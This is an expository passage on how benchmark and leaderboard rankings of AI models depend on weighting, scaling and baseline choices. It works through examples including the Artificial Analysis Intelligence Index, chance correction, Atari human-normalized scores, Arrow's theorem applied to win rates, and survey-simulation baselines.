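The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulated results. It allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach roughly 16/*k* for a single list of *k* chatbots, so it guarantees nothing for a top ten, where 16/10 is more than 100%. The method also needs many more votes from each person, roughly in proportion to the length of the list, and has to choose each comparison based on the person's earlier answers, which Arena's existing votes don't allow. The method also assumes that a person always prefers the same one of two chatbots, but many people might want one for programming and another for conversation.

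### Letting users set the weights

Another approach is to let users build their own ranking. Jung and colleagues made a website where users choose the kinds of questions that matter to them and give some of them extra weight. This can change the ranking considerably. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first on mathematics. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for processing and analysing data.

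Ten people with experience of AI or related work tried the website. One expected Claude Opus to be best but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they chose. Another, looking for a mathematics tutor, left out topics too advanced for the students. Reading the underlying questions helped several of them decide which categories were relevant.

Narrower topics leave fewer votes for each chatbot. If the 136,000 votes were spread evenly over the 53 chatbots and 53 mid-sized categories, each chatbot would have about 97 contests per category, and its win rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With the website's 400 narrowest topics, it would have about 13 contests per topic and a standard error of about 14 points. One participant sensibly ignored a 100% win rate for the chatbot Kimi because it was based on so few votes.

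Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or an incomplete understanding of their needs. A vendor could also search for weights that rank its own product first, just as the invented diagnostic system beat specialists when only group A counted. Publishing the weights would let others see this and try different weights.

User-set weights change which questions count, but not who voted on them. A hospital that counts only medical questions still gets a ranking based on the votes of whoever asked Arena about medicine, and many of those people may have been patients who couldn't tell whether the answers were right.

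## Averages over many benchmarks: scaling and weighting the tasks

Arena ranks AI models by votes. Another method is to average their results on many separate tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, published by a company that tests AI models, is one of the best-known of these averages. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

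### Three ways to weight tests equally

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of the index in October. It has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the score.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Routine work across office software | 657 | 5% |
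| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | Hard physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% |

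Four equal quarters look neutral, but giving every test or every question the same weight would look just as neutral.

| Category | Categories count equally | Tests count equally | Questions count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 25% | 33% | 16% |
| Coding | 25% | 22% | 4% |
| Science | 25% | 22% | 2% |
| General | 25% | 22% | 78% |

In the index as published, one physics problem counts 50 times as much as one factual question.

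*AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general questions. The model's official total is 26. With the same category scores, the weights in the second column raise the total to about 28 and those in the third to about 32. The model's rank would change only if the new weights raised its total more than its rivals' totals.

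Artificial Analysis (2026) said it revised the weights in September to reflect real-world use and to stop developers from gaming the index. It doubled the share of the score that comes from private questions or hidden answers to 40%, and version 5 raised it to 60%. Preventing gaming is mostly about accuracy, because a model that has trained on a test's answers gets a misleading score. Reflecting real-world use also involves a value choice about whose use counts. Neither reason explains why coding and science should count equally.

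### Would other weights change the ranking?

Some rankings hardly depend on the weights. In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, 杨 (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than Google's Gemini 4 Argon on FrontierCode (28% to 25.7%) but lower overall (32 points to 50). FrontierCode makes up 15% of the total, so the two models must average about 33 and 54 on the other tests. If those tests keep their relative weights, DeepSeek leads only when FrontierCode makes up more than 90% of the score.

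The top of the ranking is closer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, at about 62, and three points behind Claude Fable 5.2. But GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science. If that lead were 10 points, raising the test's weight from 15% to about 35% would put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall. A laboratory that wants a research assistant could reasonably choose that weighting.

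A new version of the index can also change the size of a gap without reversing it. Version 5 widened the gap between the best model and the best one with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from 3 points to 12. 杨 points to the new private questions and the heavier weight on longer practical tasks. The change corrected an error if the old gap was small because models had learned the answers to public questions, but it reflects a different view of what matters if the old gap was small because the tests gave less weight to practical work.

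The 12-point gap also depends on which models count as downloadable. It is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 46, but the developer had not yet released that model's weights. The best models that people could already download scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

Scores from different versions cannot be compared. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a 60 in June under version 4.1, while the leader in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 under version 5. The difference is not evidence that either model is better, because all nine tests in version 5 were either new or changed from version 4.1.

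### Scoring rules inside the tests

An index also contains weights that don't appear in its list of percentages. GDP.pdf gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion, and tasks have almost 13 criteria on average. In September GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%. If each criterion were equally hard and independent of the others, these results would correspond to meeting 91.7% and 90.0% of the criteria, and the all-or-nothing rule would have turned a gap of less than 2 points into one of 7. This rule makes sense for a contract summary that one mistake would make useless, but less sense for a first draft that somebody will check.

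AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for correct answers and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Hallucination here means giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Suppose model P answers half the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong, while model Q answers 40% correctly and says it doesn't know the rest. P earns 5 index points and Q earns 4 + 5 = 9. If the whole 15% went to correct answers, P would win by 7.5 to 6. Choosing between these weightings involves judging how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which is the kind of judgment that the argument from inductive risk is about.

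AA-Briefcase needs rescaling because it produces Elo ratings rather than percentages. The methodology page from Artificial Analysis gives the formula

(Elo − 500) / 2000,

with results below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 5 points on the test and 0.75 on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double its value, as if the test had twice the weight. In October Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one index point, which is worth about 133 Elo points, or winning roughly 68% of head-to-head comparisons on this test alone.

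### Correcting for chance

Multiple-choice tests raise a similar problem, because a model that guesses blindly still gets some answers right. Suppose two models take two tests, one with four options per question and one with open-ended answers.

| | Four-option test | Open-answer test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 85 | 40 | 62.5 |
| Model B, raw | 75 | 51 | 63.0 |
| Model A, corrected for chance | 80.0 | 40 | 60.0 |
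| Model B, corrected for chance | 66.7 | 51 | 58.8 |

The correction is a normalization that sets guessing at 0% and a perfect score at 100%, so A's 85 becomes (85 − 25)/75, or 80%. B leads on the raw average, but A leads after the correction. Subtracting 25 affects both models equally, so the reversal comes from dividing by 75 instead of 100, which increases A's lead on the first test from 10 points to 13.3 while B's lead on the second stays at 11. Correcting for chance ranks the models the same way as a raw average that gives the four-option test 57% of the weight, and A leads whenever that weight is above about 52%.

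Correcting for guessing multiplies the gaps between scores by 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of answers that guessing gets right. This doubles the gaps on a true-or-false test but widens them by only 11% on a test with ten options.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adopted this scaling in June 2024 for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models with downloadable weights. It acknowledged in its announcement that the change reweighted the tests. By raw average, the hardest tests were a set of difficult mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. After scaling, MMLU-Pro was replaced among the hardest by GPQA, a four-option science test on which many models scored little better than chance. A raw score of 30% becomes 6.7 on GPQA and 22.2 on MMLU-Pro.

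The correction is usually an improvement, since 25% on a four-option test is no evidence of knowledge. But it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all four options, and models can often rule out one or two. It also makes the tests comparable only at chance level and at a perfect score. Ten points in the middle may be much harder to gain on one test than on another, so an equal-weight average of corrected scores still depends on which tests the evaluator chose.

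### What "superhuman" meant on Atari

Researchers who trained programs to play old Atari video games had a harder scaling problem, because a good score is a few hundred in one game and tens of thousands in another. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, compared DeepMind's DQN program with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. They used the formula

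human-normalized score = 100 × (program − random play) / (tester − random play).

DQN reached at least 75% of the human tester's level, the threshold its paper used for comparable performance, on 29 of 49 games. ARC-AGI-3 later also scaled its results to human play, but by counting moves.

On Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684, which gives DQN a normalized score of 2,539%. The percentage is so high largely because the formula divides by the tester's lead over random play, which was small. This one game adds 52 percentage points to an average over 49 games.

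Researchers often reported the median score across games instead, which a few extreme scores can't distort. However, the median doesn't reflect how badly a program does on almost half the games. Choosing the median over the mean can reverse a ranking, as it did for results in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020).

| Measure over 55 games | DreamerV2 | IMPALA |
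|---|---|---|
| Median, tester = 100% | 215% | 192% |
| Mean, tester = 100% | 1,133% | 1,672% |
| Mean, human record = 100% | 44% | 34% |
| Mean, human record = 100%, each game capped at 100% | 28% | 23% |

Hafner and colleagues preferred the last measure, in which every game matters but none can dominate. It favours their own program, DreamerV2, but so do two of the other three measures.

The lower rows use human records, which Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde had proposed as a reference in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). Both programs score far above the tester but far below the record holders. The record on Video Pinball is about 89 million points, so DQN's normalized score on that game falls from 2,539% to 0.03%.

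Part of that gap comes from playing time. The tester's games lasted at most 5 minutes, and researchers usually stopped programs after 5 or 30 minutes. A record holder could play for hours. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore also proposed removing the time limit. Even with equal time, "superhuman" can mean better than a competent player with two hours' practice or better than everyone who has ever played. The tester is a reasonable baseline only for the first claim.

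### An irrelevant model changes the order

An evaluator can avoid scaling by using only the order of the models on each test. Early versions of the HELM benchmark, for example, ranked models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins. Vote-based rankings such as Arena's also start from comparisons.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates, and apply Arrow's theorem about elections. The theorem shows that, with at least three candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter's ranking always decides the result. One condition is that the combined order of candidates A and B should depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. Win rates violate this condition, as an invented example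 with five tests shows.

| Model | Place on tests 1–3 | Place on tests 4–5 | Win rate before C is added | Win rate after C is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 60% | 60% |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 40% | 70% |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 20% |

Adding C, the worst of the three overall, puts B ahead of A, although A still beats B on three of the five tests. This happens because B now wins at least one comparison on every test, while A loses to both B and C on the last two. B's developer could release a weak model like C to improve B's ranking.

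Ranks don't record the size of a gap, so A could come third on tests 4 and 5 while being only a fraction of a point behind both rivals. Someone could defend the new order by arguing that adding C reveals A's weakness on those tests, but third place alone doesn't establish that weakness. Averaging scores on a fixed scale avoids the problem because adding C doesn't change the other models' averages, though the evaluator then has to choose the scale.

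In experiments on 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more differently a benchmark's tests ranked the models, the more easily irrelevant changes reordered the overall ranking. For benchmarks that average scores, those changes were to the tests' scales rather than to the list of models. This is awkward for anyone who builds an index, since the usual reason for including many tests is that they measure different things.

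### High accuracy, but below a simple baseline

A new reference point can change a conclusion about every model without changing how the models rank. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can stand in for people in surveys. The study described people to the models by country, age, sex, education and other traits, and asked how such a person would answer questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. It then compared the models' answers with those of up to 687 groups of real people in the World Values Survey. An accuracy of 1 means a perfect match.

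The median accuracy over 164 combinations of model version, question and way of collecting answers was 0.83. A simple baseline that gives every group the survey's average answer scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, because the groups' answers don't differ very much on this scale. Only 7 of the 164 combinations beat it.

To measure accuracy relative to the baseline, da Silva and colleagues use

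(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which gives 0 for matching the baseline and 1 for perfection. The median was −0.56, and in 52 combinations the model's error was more than twice the baseline's.

Within each question, the ranking of the models stayed almost the same (rank correlation of at least 0.998) because the baseline was nearly identical for every model. The baseline therefore makes no difference to a researcher picking the most accurate model, but it turns an apparent success into a failure for one deciding whether a model can reproduce differences between groups.

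The baseline has an advantage because it uses the survey's real answers, which a researcher hoping to replace a survey wouldn't have. The models may therefore still be useful for estimating an unknown average, even though they score lower. But their score of 0.83 isn't evidence that they understand how groups differ, since the baseline scores higher while treating every group alike.

Averaging the rescaled scores over the four questions can change the rankings. The formula divides by about 0.085 for politics and 0.152 for religious attendance, so the same gap in accuracy counts 1.8 times as much for politics.

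Changing how the study combined its measures had a much larger effect on rankings. Its overall score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three measures: accuracy, whether the model produces as much variation between groups as the survey found, and whether the right groups differ, which is called structure. With an ordinary average instead, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to 0.669. The happiness question results for two retrained versions of a small Qwen model show why.

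| Training data | Accuracy | Variation | Structure | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican survey answers | 0.860 | 0.308 | 0.146 | 0.338 | 0.438 |
| Answers from American subgroups | 0.898 | 0.485 | 0.036 | 0.250 | 0.473 |

The second model wins on the ordinary average because its higher accuracy and variation make up for very poor structure. With the geometric mean, high scores make up for low ones much less, and a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. Da Silva and colleagues chose it because they consider all three qualities necessary. That suits a study of differences between groups, but somebody who needs only a rough match for each group could look at accuracy alone.

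### The case for a single score

Artificial Analysis calls its index a more useful summary for comparing language models than any other existing metric, but warns that it may not suit every use. A single number is practical because few buyers have time to study nine results for each of more than 70 models. Raschka uses the total as a broad check on a new release. Averaging also reduces the effect of luck on any one test. If the publisher fixes the weights before a model comes out, the model's developer can't present its best result as the overall one.

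These advantages are greatest when the gaps are large, as between Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A lead of one or two points is a much weaker guide to which model a particular person should use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds that a score discards most of what a test records. Once several models get nearly everything right, their scores can't separate them, and the test barely affects their ranking, whatever its weight. In the paper's experiments, an AI judge that compared how models had solved easy tasks predicted their ability on harder ones with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the scores.

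### Who should set the weights

Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, so readers who can see the individual results can apply their own. It also offers separate indexes for professions such as law and medicine, and bases the weights in each on how often each ability appears in the field's real tasks. Its finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to practical knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge.

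*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a rival benchmark, argues that benchmarks should not choose fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Kan and colleagues think AI's effects will be concentrated in a few areas, so GDPx tests 11, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on GDPx, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Intelligence Index. The two rankings use different tasks, so the weights alone may not explain the reversal. GDPx may suit investors tracking the most advanced models, but a city council choosing software for its staff has little reason to prefer it.

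Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes asking the people affected. Researchers would show them imaginary systems with different mixtures of qualities, such as accuracy, speed and clarity, and work out from their choices how much each quality matters to them. The weight of quality *k* would be

Σ *a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ / Σ *a*ₕ,

where *w*ₕₖ is the weight that group *h* gives the quality and *a*ₕ is the importance of the group. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which developers set all the weights.

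Waggoner's proposal is theoretical, and its measure of how much a quality matters needs repair. It adds up the values a person gives to all the quality's levels, such as slow, medium and fast. Under a common convention, these values sum to zero for every quality, so all the weights would be equal. Researchers who use this kind of survey normally take the difference between the values of the best and worst levels instead.

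Even with good measurements, somebody must decide how much each group counts. In the earlier example of models A and B, A wins on raw scores if the four-option test has more than about 52% of the weight. Suppose one group of users wants to give that test 70% and another wants to give it 40%. If the groups count equally, the test gets 55% and A wins. If they count by size and the second group is twice as large, the test gets 50% and B wins.
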